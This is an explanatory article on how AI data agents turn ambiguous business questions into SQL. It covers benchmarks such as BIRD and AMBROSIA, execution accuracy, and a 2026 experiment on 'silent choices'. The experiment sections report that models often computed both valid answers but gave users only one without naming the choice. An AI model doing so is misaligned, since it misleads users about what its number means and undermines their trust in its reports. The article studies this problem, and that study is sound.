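# How AI data agents handle ambiguous business questions

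## What a business question can leave open

A data agent is an AI system that answers questions in ordinary language by finding, querying and interpreting a company's data. Commercial examples include Snowflake's Cortex Analyst, Databricks' Genie and Microsoft's Fabric data agent. A manager types "How many active customers did we have in March?" and the agent returns a number, without an analyst having to write a query. But there are often several ways to calculate the answer, and they give different results. A human analyst might ask which one the manager wants, whereas an agent may pick one itself, and the manager may never learn that others were possible.

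### From a question to a number

Most companies keep their business records in relational databases, which store data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an account or an order, and each column holds one property of it, such as a date or a price. A software firm might have an `accounts` table with a row for every account and a `logins` table with a row for every login. To find which paying accounts logged in, a query has to match the rows of both tables by account number, an operation called a join. An account with twelve logins appears in twelve of the joined rows, so counting rows counts that customer twelve times.

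SQL is the language in which people and programs query such databases. A query names the columns to return, the tables to take them from and the conditions that rows must meet. This one counts the accounts that logged in during March 2026:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)
FROM logins
WHERE login_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
```

The word `DISTINCT` makes the database count each account once, however often it logged in.

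Text-to-SQL turns the manager's sentence into code like this. Typically a language model receives the question, the schema (the list of tables and columns) and perhaps some sample rows, and writes a query. The database runs it, and the agent turns the result into an answer. Some agents first run a few small queries to explore the data. Finding the right tables can be difficult. *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!*, by Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, describes one of Microsoft's internal financial data warehouses, which has 632 tables with more than 4,000 columns, and a product-usage dataset with 2,281 tables and 65,000 columns. Many of the column names are abbreviations that only insiders understand.

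### Six accounts, ten interpretations

Suppose the software firm has six accounts.

| Account | Status in March | Logged in during March? |
|---|---|---|
| A | paying | yes, on 3 March |
| B | paying | no |
| C | on trial | yes |
| D | paying, but a test account | yes |
| E | paying | yes |
| F | paying until it cancelled on 10 March | yes, on 2 March |

If an active customer is one who logged in during March, the answer is 5, which is everyone but B. If it is one who was paying on 31 March, the answer is 4, because B is added and C and F drop out. Requiring both conditions and excluding D, which is a test account, gives 2, and the SQL is correct in all three cases.

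Each of these calculations is one interpretation of the question, and there are others. "Paying" can mean paying on the last day of the month or on any day in it, which determines whether F counts. Test accounts can be included or excluded under every rule. Together, these choices already produce ten interpretations.

| Rule for "active in March" | With test accounts | Without test accounts |
|---|---|---|
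| Logged in | 5 (A, C, D, E, F) | 4 (A, C, E, F) |
| Paying on 31 March | 4 (A, B, D, E) | 3 (A, B, E) |
| Paying on any day in March | 5 (A, B, D, E, F) | 4 (A, B, E, F) |
| Logged in and paying on 31 March | 3 (A, D, E) | 2 (A, E) |
| Logged in and paying on any day in March | 4 (A, D, E, F) | 3 (A, E, F) |

Four of the ten give the answer 4, but each counts a different set of customers. Two departments that both report 4 may therefore mean different things by "active", and their numbers can differ in April even if nobody changes a query.

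If one company can hold several accounts, "customer" may mean the account or the company, which doubles the ten interpretations to twenty. (If A and E belong to the same company, the strictest count falls from 2 to 1.) In general, *k* independent choices with two options each make 2<sup>*k*</sup> interpretations, so five such choices make 32. "Active customers" becomes a metric, a business quantity with a rule for computing it, only when somebody settles all of these choices.

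### BIRD, Spider and execution accuracy

Researchers mostly measure text-to-SQL performance with benchmarks, which are collections of questions. For each question, the benchmark's creators write a reference query, the SQL they treat as correct. Two benchmarks come up often.

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the older dataset, has 10,181 questions and 5,693 queries on 200 databases, which 11 college students wrote in about 1,000 hours. Yu and colleagues tried to keep ambiguous questions out. The students would not ask for "the most popular class at University X", because popularity could mean the class's rating or its enrolment. They would ask for the class that the largest number of students take. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that people do ask real databases ambiguous questions, but left those questions for future work.

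BIRD came five years later and is closer to company data. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) presents its 12,751 pairs of questions and queries on 95 databases with messy values. Many questions come with a note, called evidence, that supplies knowledge the question leaves unstated, such as the rule that only accounts of type "OWNER" are eligible for loans. Two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question, and if their results differed, experts discussed the queries until they reached a consensus. This procedure catches mistakes well, but when the annotators disagree because the question allows both results, it still keeps one reference query and no record of the other.

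Human performance on BIRD suggests how much the notes matter. The participants, described on the BIRD leaderboard as data engineers and database students, answered 92.96% of the test questions correctly with the notes and 72.37% without them. Without the notes, they had the same SQL skills but lacked facts about what the words and stored values meant. A data agent newly deployed at a company lacks roughly the same kind of facts.

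These percentages are execution accuracy. For each question *n* of *N*, a program runs the reference query and the model's query and compares the result sets, V<sub>n</sub> and V̂<sub>n</sub>:

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

The indicator is 1 if the results are identical and 0 otherwise. Comparing results instead of code is sensible because SQL allows many ways to write the same calculation. In 2023 the best plain model in Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4, scored 54.89%. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, gave 100 BIRD questions to four much newer models, which answered between 49% and 74% of them correctly. These scores are low for models that write most SQL without trouble, partly because of the questions themselves.

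Execution accuracy can reward a wrong query and reject a reasonable one, as the six accounts show. Suppose the reference query counts accounts paying on 31 March and returns 4. A model that counts accounts that logged in, excluding test accounts, also returns 4 and scores a point, though it has counted C and F in place of B and D. Yu and colleagues warned of such chance matches in 2018. A model that applies the careful rule many managers would want returns 2 and scores zero.

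### Ambiguity and its neighbours

Floratou and colleagues proposed a formal definition of an ambiguous database question, and Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, extended it to cover what the system knows beyond the database. Let *q* be the question, *D* the database, and *K* the available knowledge, such as a data dictionary or a note of the BIRD kind. Take every valid query that one could write for *D*, counting equivalent queries as one, and keep each query that correctly answers *q* in the light of *K*. Call the set that remains *A*(*q*, *D*, *K*). The question is ambiguous if

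$$|A(q, D, K)| \ge 2,$$

which means that at least two non-equivalent queries are left in the set. Two queries are non-equivalent if some state of the database exists in which they return different results. Rewriting a join as a nested query therefore does not make a question ambiguous.

Whether a question is ambiguous depends on *K* as well as on its wording. "How many active customers did we have in March?" has at least ten members in its set when the agent has only the tables. If *K* contains the sentence "an active customer is a non-test account that logged in during the month and was paying on its last day", the set shrinks to one. The same question can therefore be ambiguous at one firm and clear at another that has written down its rule.

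If the set is empty, the question is unanswerable. A simple case is a question about how satisfied customers were in March at a firm that has never run a survey. Less obvious cases are dangerous because a query can look right anyway. Floratou and colleagues imagine a table of singers in which the column `year` holds the year of each singer's first album. If someone asks how many singers died of covid in 2021, a model is likely to filter on `year = 2021`. The database will accept the query, but the result has nothing to do with the year of death.

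A query is wrong if it fits no possible interpretation of the question. For example, counting the rows of `logins` doesn't give the number of customers under any interpretation of "customer". Better SQL can fix this kind of error, but a model that writes flawless SQL can still misinterpret an ambiguous question.

Some ambiguities do not change the result on the current data. On the March data, "logged in, no test accounts" and "paying on 31 March" both give 4. They are still non-equivalent by the definition above, because they would give different results on some other data. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, uses a narrower test, under which two queries are non-equivalent if their execution results differ in more than layout. That test is the relevant one for a manager who reads one number once, but it is too lenient for a dashboard that reruns the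 query every month. An *open choice* is a point on which a question and its context allow two or more interpretations with different results. It becomes a *silent choice* when the agent settles it without telling the user.

The definition relies on someone judging whether a query "correctly answers" a question, and people disagree. Floratou and colleagues asked two people to mark the ambiguous questions in KaggleDBQA, a benchmark of 272 questions, and the two agreed on only about 62% of them. The definition also treats every interpretation as either valid or invalid, although Floratou and colleagues note that some are likelier than others. Convention settles many ambiguities too. "Between 10 and 20" could exclude the endpoints, but Xu and colleagues found that 254 of 255 BIRD and Spider reference queries for "between" questions that didn't specify include them, so an agent that asked about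 endpoints every time would be tiresome.

### Kinds of open choice

Researchers have categorized open choices in different ways. Saparina and Lapata look at language and deliberately leave out missing values and output format. Sullutrone and colleagues add facts about the user and contradictions in a company's documents. Xu and colleagues look mainly at the calculation. Together, their categories give a list of ten kinds of open choice that covers most of what a business question can leave open.

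| Kind | Business question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "List managers and analysts in Berlin." | Are only the analysts in Berlin, or both groups? |
| Column or table | "What was revenue by region?" | The customer's region or the sales office's? |
| Vague term | "Who are our large customers?" | Large from what amount upwards? |
| Formula | "What is our average margin?" | The mean of the products' margins, or total profit over total revenue? |
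| Counting unit | "How many sales did we make in May?" | Orders or order lines? |
| Ties | "What are our five best-selling products?" | Exactly five, or everything level with the fifth? |
| Missing values | "How many orders does a customer place on average?" | Do customers without orders count as zero? |
| Time window | "What did we sell last quarter?" | The last calendar quarter or the last 90 days? |
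| Facts about the user | "Is my team on target?" | Which team? |
| Conflicting definitions | "What was churn in June?" | Lost accounts, as one document defines it, or lost revenue, as another does? |

"Active customers in March" is ambiguous in several of these ways. "Active" is vague, "customer" doesn't specify the unit to count, and "in March" leaves the exact time window open.

Ambiguities in a question's wording are easier to notice. *AMBROSIA* includes the question "What activities does each gym offer?", which could mean a list for each gym or only the activities that all gyms share. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) gives the example of "the rating of each hotel", which could mean the number of stars or the guest review score. The choice of column can change a result substantially. For a BIRD question about schools in Riverside, Xu and colleagues report that the query returns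 six rows if it filters on district, seven on city and sixty on county.

Choices in the calculation are harder to spot, because nothing in the question's wording indicates them. Xu and colleagues give the example of the average rental price per day for two films. Both cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the films' daily prices gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average duration gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. A finance department faces the same choice whenever it averages a ratio, such as margin, conversion or cost per order.

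A single SQL keyword often determines what a query counts and how it treats ties and missing values, so these choices are easy to miss. In one of Xu and colleagues' test requests, on a student club's database, the number of attendees is 297 if the query counts attendance entries and 30 if it counts each person once. A request for the top ten films by number of copies returns 10 rows with a strict limit and 72 if it includes every film tied with the tenth. Another request, on motor-racing data, compares drivers with the average driver. One ratio in the answer is 4.1 if the average covers only drivers who took part in qualifying, and 22.6 if it counts the others as zero.

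The answer to a business question can depend on whether a time window includes a particular day. A question in BIRD's banking database asks for a client's first transaction after opening an account, but doesn't specify whether a transaction on the opening day counts.

A question can be ambiguous because its answer depends on who is asking. Sullutrone and colleagues class "What are my courses?" as ambiguous because there is one valid query for each person who might be asking. A company's agent often knows who has logged in and can choose the right query without asking. When definitions conflict, however, more documentation can make the problem worse. A semantic layer is a maintained description of a company's data and metrics that people and software consult or that generates the queries. It removes the conflict only if it replaces the competing definitions of a metric with one.

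It is not always clear whether a question is ambiguous or unanswerable. Sullutrone and colleagues treat a question as unanswerable if it depends on an objective fact or policy that neither the database nor the knowledge base contains. Suppose a company has an official rule for who counts as an "active customer", but the agent cannot see it. A question about active customers could be called ambiguous because the term is vague, or unanswerable because the policy is missing. The agent can still produce a number, but it may well be based on a definition that breaks the company's rule.

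### Why a query that runs is the dangerous one

A query with a misspelt column name stops with an error, so the user knows to try again or call an analyst. A query that runs returns a number, and 5 active customers looks as plausible as 2. Anyone can check the count by hand when there are six accounts, but nobody does when there are sixty thousand. Many users never read the SQL either. Xu and colleagues argue that for these users a failed query is safe, and the danger is a plausible number based on a different calculation from the one they meant. Tools that look for wrong SQL offer little protection, because the SQL is right under one interpretation of the question. Current models often choose an interpretation without telling the user.

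The best-known example of how much such a choice can matter comes from economics rather than AI. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that, between 1946 and 2009, average annual growth in 20 advanced economies was −0.1% when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP and 2.8% to 4.1% at lower debt levels. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the work to support austerity. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the −0.1% figure and got 2.2%.

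The change had several causes. A formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet stopped five rows short and left out five countries, including Belgium, which had 25 years of high debt. They also excluded early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without explaining why. Somebody miscopied New Zealand's average growth of −7.6% as −7.9%. Reinhart and Rogoff also averaged growth within each country and then across countries, so New Zealand's one remaining year of high debt, 1951, counted as much as Britain's nineteen.

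Herndon and colleagues put the spreadsheet error, the missing years and the equal weighting of countries separately into the corrected calculation, and each lowered growth only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Most of the drop came from combining the missing years with equal weighting. Without the years 1946 to 1949, New Zealand's average falls from 2.6% to −7.6%, and equal weighting gives that outlier as much influence as any other country's average. Together, these two choices lower the growth figure to 0.3%. Adding the spreadsheet error lowers it to 0.0%, and the miscopied number lowers it to −0.1%.

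The short formula and the miscopied number are plain errors, like wrong SQL. The weighting is an open choice between counting countries and counting years. Herndon and colleagues consider Reinhart and Rogoff's choice inappropriate, but concede that nineteen consecutive British years are not nineteen independent observations and perhaps do not deserve nineteen times the weight of one year in New Zealand. They object that Reinhart and Rogoff did not justify the method in either version of the paper. An outsider also could not have reconstructed the result from the published data. Herndon and colleagues tried and failed, and found the causes only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet in April 2013, three years after publication.

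## Experiments that vary one choice at a time

Herndon and colleagues could trace the −0.1% figure only once they had the working spreadsheet. Data agents are easier to study because an experimenter can deliberately put an open choice into a request and compute the valid answers beforehand. If the agent returns only one of two valid answers, it may be unable to write the SQL for the other, in which case a stronger model would help, or it may be able to write that SQL but not mention the alternative. Xu and colleagues published an experiment in November 2026 that distinguishes these cases, the most direct measurement of silent choices so far. They found that current models can usually compute the answer they leave out.

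### Three requests in place of one

Each test consists of three requests about the same database. One allows only interpretation A, another allows only interpretation B, and the third allows either. The requests are otherwise identical, including their filters, columns and sort order. Each interpretation has its own reference query.

Take the rental prices again. The specific request for A asks for the average of each film's daily price. The specific request for B tells the model to divide the average price by the average duration, and the open one says only "average rental price per day". For the two $6 films, one rented for two days and the other for six, A gives $2.00 and B gives $1.50. Both results are averages of the same daily prices, with different weights. If film *i* costs *p<sub>i</sub>* for *d<sub>i</sub>* days, then

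$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{d_i}, \qquad B = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i d_i} = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\cdot\frac{p_i}{d_i}.$$

A counts every film once. B weights each film by its rental days, so the six-day film gets three quarters of the weight and the average is ¼ × $3 + ¾ × $1 = $1.50. On the film database in the experiment, switching from A to B reverses a ranking. G-rated films cost more per day than R-rated films under A ($0.668 versus $0.662) but less under B ($0.597 versus $0.616). A manager who asks which rating costs more per day to rent therefore gets an answer that depends on the weighting, which the question doesn't specify.

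The three requests distinguish three kinds of error. A wrong answer to a specific request is a failure to compute. If a model answers the specific request for B correctly but leaves B out when the request is open, it has failed to report. If it raises the choice in reply to a specific request, whose wording has already settled it, that is a false alarm. The test counts false alarms because a model could otherwise score well by adding as many alternatives as it can to every answer.

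The models received the same instructions with all three requests. They were to write the SQL, briefly state any important assumption that neither the request nor the accompanying material settled, and add a query for any other interpretation that the request supports. They could return one main query and up to two alternatives. The results therefore apply to models instructed to report open choices, and an agent prompted only for a query may well report fewer.

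A program ran every query and compared its result with the two reference results. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, assessed whether each explanation mentioned that the choice was open, since this is harder to score by program. The judge was not told which model had written each response, and it was not one of the models tested.

### How the sets were built and reviewed

Writing three requests that differ in only one respect is hard. Xu and colleagues began with a program that generates multi-step queries, such as an average per group followed by a comparison with the average across groups. They ran it on 12 databases, four each from the benchmarks BIRD, Spider and LiveSQLBench. The program also describes each query exactly in words, so the researchers had a full list of what a specific request must state.

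The choices came from failures on BIRD and Spider. If a model got a question wrong as worded but right when given an exact description of the reference query, the wording was at fault. Sometimes the wording had left a choice open. Opus picked a choice of this kind for a generated query and edited the SQL to match the other interpretation. Code then checked that the two queries returned different results. Opus wrote the three requests from a plan that listed what they had to share. In a trial on 60 tasks, 52 of the drafts written from such a plan kept all the shared requirements, compared with 32 of those written without one.

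Two models, Opus and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the sets. A set passed if both models accepted each specific request for its own interpretation only and at least one model accepted the open request for both interpretations. Two of the researchers then read the 307 sets that passed, without seeing any test results, and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation.

In most of the 75 rejected sets, the "open" request already favored one interpretation, or convention settled the choice. All 17 sets about date ranges failed because they used "between", which by convention includes both ends. Another 15 failed because words such as "passes" or "clears" mean that a value must lie above the cutoff.

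In the last filter, Xu and colleagues removed kinds of choice on which real queries hardly ever differ. They kept a kind only if at least 1% of the BIRD and Spider reference queries for questions that leave that choice open use the less common interpretation. That left 204 sets: 61 on the level at which to average, 47 on counting units, 42 on whether a cutoff includes the cutoff value, 29 on missing values, 24 on ties, and one on a negation.

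This selection made the result less dramatic. The models returned both interpretations less often on the sets before human review than on the final 204.

### What the four models did

The four models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. All four received each database's schema and documentation and answered in a single call. On the specific requests, 80–98% of their answers were correct. On the open requests, they often returned a result for only one of two interpretations, although they could compute both.

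| Model | Both returned, all kinds of choice | Both returned, filter choices only | Choice named, filter choices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% | 36 of 41 | 38 of 43 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% | 32 of 42 | 35 of 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 33 of 42 | 40 of 43 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% | 14 of 38 | 25 of 43 |

The percentages cover only the sets in which the same model answered both specific requests correctly, so a missing interpretation can't be explained by the model being unable to write the SQL. The other two columns cover the 43 sets in which the choice is about a filter, nearly all of them about cutoffs. The larger model in each family returned both interpretations two to three times as often as the smaller one. But even Sonnet, the best of the four, left one out in about 40% of the sets it could compute.

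A model can also warn the user without giving the second number. Xu and colleagues count a model as naming the choice if its explanation describes the choice as open, whether or not it supplies the other query. Across all 204 sets, the models named the choice in 38–70% of cases, depending on the model.

This rate differs from the percentages in the table. GPT-6 Luna returned both interpretations in 15% of the sets it could compute. In some of the other 85%, it named the choice but returned only one interpretation, so those choices were not silent. Similarly, Haiku named the choice in 40 of 43 filter sets but returned both interpretations in only 33 of 42. The rate for returning both leaves out sets the model could not compute, while the naming rate includes them, so subtracting one from the other does not show how often a model names the choice without returning both interpretations. Xu and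 colleagues counted those cases directly. Among the sets in which a model named the choice and could compute both interpretations, it returned only one in 10–65%, depending on the model, and GPT-6 Luna did so most often.

The share of sets in which a model did not name the choice, 30–62%, is a better measure of silent choices. Even this may be slightly too high, because a response can describe its own calculation ("the average of each film's daily price") without saying that another was possible, and the judge would not count this as naming the choice. These descriptions matched the SQL in 99–100% of the responses that gave one. A manager who knows both ways of averaging could spot the choice from the description, but would probably miss it if they had never thought about the difference.

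Models could usually compute the interpretations they missed. In 72–94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, the same model got it right when asked for it specifically. For Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, the most common outcome of an open request was that the model could compute both interpretations but gave only one and didn't mention the choice. This was the second most common outcome for Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol.

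Asking the models to explain their assumptions did not cause these failures by distracting them from the SQL. When Xu and colleagues asked for SQL alone, each model's number of correct answers to the 204 specific requests changed by at most nine. Each model called a settled choice open in at most one of its 204 responses to these requests, and no model offered the interpretation that the wording had ruled out. Each model did add alternatives in 4 to 20 of the responses, but on points that the sets were not testing.

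#### Asking the same question several times

A common way to check a language model's answer is to ask again and see whether it changes. Xu and colleagues tried this on 55 randomly drawn sets, collecting five SQL-only answers per set from each model. No model's five answers included both interpretations in more than 14 sets. When Sonnet was prompted for assumptions, a single response included both in 34 sets.

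In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) similarly found, with other models, that drawing several answers in parallel did not recover the range of interpretations that an ambiguous question allows. Five identical answers from an agent are therefore poor evidence that a question was clear, because the agent may have chosen the same interpretation each time without saying so.

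### Ties, counts and the conventional answer

How often a model reports a choice depends heavily on the kind of choice. Among the sets it could compute, Sonnet returned both interpretations in 68% of those about the level of averaging and 43% of those about counting units. For ties, it did so in one set out of 22, and no other model did so in more than one.

These examples, including some from the previous section, show how uneven the reporting is:

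| Open request | The two results | Haiku | Sonnet | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rental price per day, by film rating | each film counts once, or longer rentals count more | one, silently | both | one, silently | one, choice named |
| Number of attendees, by event status | 297 attendance entries or 30 people | one, silently | both | one, silently | one, silently |
| Top 10 bank districts by share of accounts | 10 rows, or 12 with ties | one, silently | one, choice named | one, silently | one, silently |
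| Drivers' qualifying entries relative to the average driver | ratio of 4.1 or 22.6 | one, silently | both | both | both |
| Average of large standing orders, with 2,802 as the cutoff | with or without orders of exactly 2,802 | both | both | both | both |

Xu and colleagues suggest that ties and counting units are hard to notice because the choice appears only in the SQL, in a `LIMIT` or in a `COUNT` over a join, and the request doesn't mention either. Cutoffs are easier to notice because the request mentions them. Of the 42 cutoff requests, 40 give a value "as the cutoff" or "threshold" without saying "at least" or "more than", which leaves open whether the value itself counts. The models returned both interpretations of a cutoff in 115 of the 159 cases in which they could compute both. The cutoff sets make up a fifth of the test and raise its averages, but the models almost never returned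 both lists for a "top ten" request with a tie at the bottom, which is a common business question.

When the models do choose an interpretation, they mostly choose the conventional one, at least on these tests. In 61 of the sets on ties and counting, one interpretation is usual in BIRD and Spider reference queries, which typically return exactly ten rows for a top ten and count joined rows for a count. When a model's main answer matched either interpretation, it matched the usual one 76–91% of the time, depending on the model. The usual interpretation also takes simpler SQL, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models learned the convention from existing queries or just wrote the shortest query that works.

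Either way, the convention can be bad for a company. If a query counts joined rows, it can count a customer with twelve logins as twelve customers. Users also can't rely on a model to follow the convention, because the same models took the other interpretation more often on BIRD's own tie and counting questions.

### What the request sets leave out

Every open request in the experiment was designed to leave a choice open, so the results don't show how many of a company's questions do. Each set also tests only one choice, while a question like "How many active customers did we have in March?" leaves several open. The tests therefore don't show how often a model mentions one choice, such as whether to count test accounts, but misses another, such as what "active" means. Only two interpretations count towards the score, so a model neither gains nor loses by giving a third valid one. Xu and colleagues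 point out that if requests allow a third, the share answered with *every* valid interpretation can only be lower than the share they report.

The setting is tidier than a company's. The 12 benchmark databases are small and came with documentation, while Microsoft's warehouse has 632 tables with cryptic column names. The requests are also unusually thorough. One asks for the number of members per major and each major's share of the total, then specifies the ten highest shares, their order and no rounding. A manager would type "members by major". The careful wording makes the comparison clean because it leaves only one thing open, but it is hard to say how it affects the results. One gap in a detailed request may be easier to overlook than five gaps in a short one, or it may stand out more.

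The experiment involved no real users, so it measures only what a response contains. Xu and colleagues leave it to a future study to test whether a manager would read the explanation, understand it or ask for the other number.

Claude models wrote and reviewed the requests and judged the explanations, and two Claude models were also among the models tested, so the researchers checked for favouritism. When the models could first explore the databases, GPT-6 Sol got 395 of the 408 specific requests right and Sonnet got 396, so the Claude-written wording gave Sonnet no visible advantage. GPT-6 Sol also rewrote the open requests in 60 random sets, and no model's rate of returning both interpretations changed significantly, though 60 sets are too few to rule out a modest change. The judge did not seem to favour Claude models either, since among responses that gave only one interpretation, it credited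 GPT-6 Luna most often with naming the choice.

A smaller concern is that Sonnet was both a reviewer and a test subject. A set could pass because Sonnet recognised its ambiguity, so the selection may have favoured choices that Sonnet notices. The human reviewers could reject such sets, but they could not restore sets that had already failed. This might have inflated Sonnet's 58%, but it can't explain why all four models leave out interpretations that they can compute.

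### AmbiQT and AMBROSIA

Researchers had been testing models on deliberately ambiguous database questions since 2023. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, built a benchmark called AmbiQT by leaving Spider's questions alone and altering its databases, so that each question had two valid queries. They did this in four ways:

- For 1,240 questions, they replaced a column with two whose names are synonyms, which ChatGPT supplied.
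- For 1,417 questions, they did the same with a table.
- For 288 questions, they put a column into a separate table as well, which made it unclear whether the query needs a join.
- For 101 questions, they added a table of ready-made totals and averages, so that a query could either look up the figure or calculate it.

A model covered a question fully if both queries appeared among its five best attempts. The 2023 version of ChatGPT found at least one of them in 53–78% of cases, depending on the kind of ambiguity, but both in only 9–37%. When Bhaskar and colleagues read the outputs of ChatGPT and a smaller model, they found mostly minor variations on the first attempt. Tripling the number of outputs from the smaller model helped little, except when the ambiguity was in a table's name.

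Saparina and Lapata objected that a well-designed database wouldn't contain two copies of the same table under different names. For AMBROSIA, in 2024, they generated 846 new databases whose contents make a question ambiguous without such duplicates. For example, the database for "What activities does each gym offer?" lists several classes for a gym, including yoga, which the gyms have in common. A small language model generated 1,883 candidate concepts, and the researchers kept 881. The model then generated the tables, typically with three to five rows each. People wrote 1,277 ambiguous questions and a clear version for each interpretation.

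The questions in AMBROSIA are ambiguous because of their wording. In some, the scope of a word such as "each" is unclear. In others, a phrase could belong to more than one part of the sentence. The rest use a vague term, such as "banking institution", which could mean the bank or the branch.

Scores in 2024 were low, even though the prompt said that questions might be ambiguous and asked for a query for each interpretation. The best model, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the interpretations of ambiguous questions. It found every interpretation for 1.9% of those questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. The models' answers were also strongly skewed toward particular interpretations. When a condition could apply to two groups or only to the nearer one, as in "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract", Llama applied it to both in 98% of the questions for which it found any correct answer.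 But it also answered only 24% of the clear versions of these questions correctly, so much of its failure came from an inability to write the SQL.

Later models have done better. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* reports that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to list interpretations, found all of them for 18% of ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. A much smaller model that Saparina and Lapata trained for the task reached 74%. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted for several interpretations, found all the expected ones for 59% of questions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 18%, because 309 of the 440 questions were clear and had only one interpretation.

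AMBROSIA's scoring can also be too strict. One question asks for lobbies or terraces that can accommodate 500 people, but its reference query matches only a size of exactly 500. Yin and colleagues note that their system took this to mean at least 500, as most people would, and got no credit.

AMBROSIA has a clear version for every interpretation, so in 2026 Xu and colleagues could also use it to test whether models can compute the interpretations they miss. They gave each of their four models 120 of its ambiguous questions. When given the clear version, the models could compute 49–66% of the interpretations they had missed, compared with 72–94% on the request sets. Inability to produce the expected SQL therefore explains more of the misses on AMBROSIA, though some of the difference may come from strict scoring, as in the "accommodate 500 people" example.

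Even when a model answered every clear version of a question correctly, it still returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous version in only 12–28% of cases. This matters because people wrote these questions, and because the ambiguities are of a different kind. Forty of the 120 questions are ambiguous about which column or value a vague word refers to, which the request sets do not cover. On those forty, the models could compute 48–56% of the interpretations they failed to return.

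*ARCS* (2026), which presents a newer evaluation of ambiguous questions, points out that each question in AmbiQT and AMBROSIA has at most one point of ambiguity, with two or three interpretations. The request sets share this restriction.

In most of these tests, the researchers told the models that a question might be ambiguous or asked them to report alternatives. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave no such hint in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*. They posed each of 1,141 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions once per interpretation, for a total of 2,689 conversations. In each conversation, a simulated user had one interpretation in mind and could answer clarifying questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly answered immediately, and each averaged 0.89 wrong assumptions per conversation.

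Only 38% of Claude's conversations and 36% of GPT-5.4's were free of wrong assumptions and of repeated or irrelevant questions. A model that never asks the user anything and always gives the same answer to the same question could match the user's intended interpretation in at most 1,141 of the 2,689 conversations, or 42%. Claude and GPT-5.4 both scored below that, even though they could ask which interpretation the user meant.

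## Audits of benchmarks and of failed answers

Researchers made the open requests in those experiments ambiguous on purpose. Ordinary benchmarks also contain open choices, mostly by accident, and their scoring can't show whether a model made one without saying so. Suppose a question has two valid interpretations, A and B, and the reference query computes A. A model that returns A gets the point whether or not it explains that B was possible, while a model that returns B gets nothing, however well it explains itself. On such a question, execution accuracy measures whether the model guessed the interpretation used in the reference query.

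Xu and colleagues estimated how much the wording of benchmark questions could matter. Four models answered 49–74% of 100 BIRD questions correctly. When they received an exact description of the reference query in words, they got 96–100% right, so they could write nearly all of the SQL. The gap is an upper limit on the effect of ambiguity, because the description also reveals the expected columns, stored values and output format.

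### Unwritten conventions in BIRD and Spider

Xu and colleagues used a program to read the reference queries and find out how the benchmarks' authors settle open choices. They counted a choice as open if neither the question nor its evidence note contained a word that settles it, such as "all" for ties or "distinct" for counts. Every group of authors used the same interpretation for missing values, join types and the endpoints of "between" in at least 91% of the open questions.

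The groups that wrote the reference queries handle ties and counts differently. When an open question asks for the largest or smallest of something, the queries written for BIRD and for Spider itself return a single row over 90% of the time. Spider also includes questions from older datasets, and in two of these, Geo and Restaurants, the reference queries return a single row for only 21 of 247. For counts over a join, BIRD's queries count the joined rows in most open questions, while those in three other imported datasets do so in none of 39. The same choice by a model can therefore be marked right on BIRD and wrong on Spider. Each group's training data follows the same convention as its reference queries, so developers who put BIRD examples into a prompt may also pass on BIRD's way of counting.

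These conventions often change the answer. Xu and colleagues took 664 open questions from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, which researchers use for their own tests, and edited each reference query to compute the other interpretation. The answer changed for 156 of the 664, or 23%.

One of these questions asks how many bank accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a partner at bank AB. The query has to join accounts to transactions, so an account appears once for every matching transaction. In simplified form, the two interpretations differ by one word:

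```sql
COUNT(account_id)            -- 2,260 joined rows
COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)   -- 55 accounts
```

BIRD's reference answer is 2,260 because it counts each of the 55 accounts once for every row it appears in, about 41 times on average. A model that counts each account only once answers 55 and scores zero.

Xu and colleagues then checked how often this happens to real answers. They started with 137 development questions on which a different treatment of ties, counts or joins changes the result. Two of them read the questions and kept 79 for which they considered both interpretations valid. Four models answered each question once, giving 316 answers. BIRD's scoring accepts 80 of these, or 25%. Another 99 match the other interpretation, and accepting them too raises accuracy to 57%. On 17 questions, all four models gave the interpretation that BIRD rejects, including these:

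| Question, shortened | BIRD's reference | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the tallest superhero? | 1 hero | 2 tied heroes |
| Which cards in a set have the highest mana cost? | 1 card | 12 tied cards |
| How many banned cards have a white border? | 258 rows | 89 cards |
| How many patients with a normal enzyme level are male? | 1,924 lab records | 45 patients |

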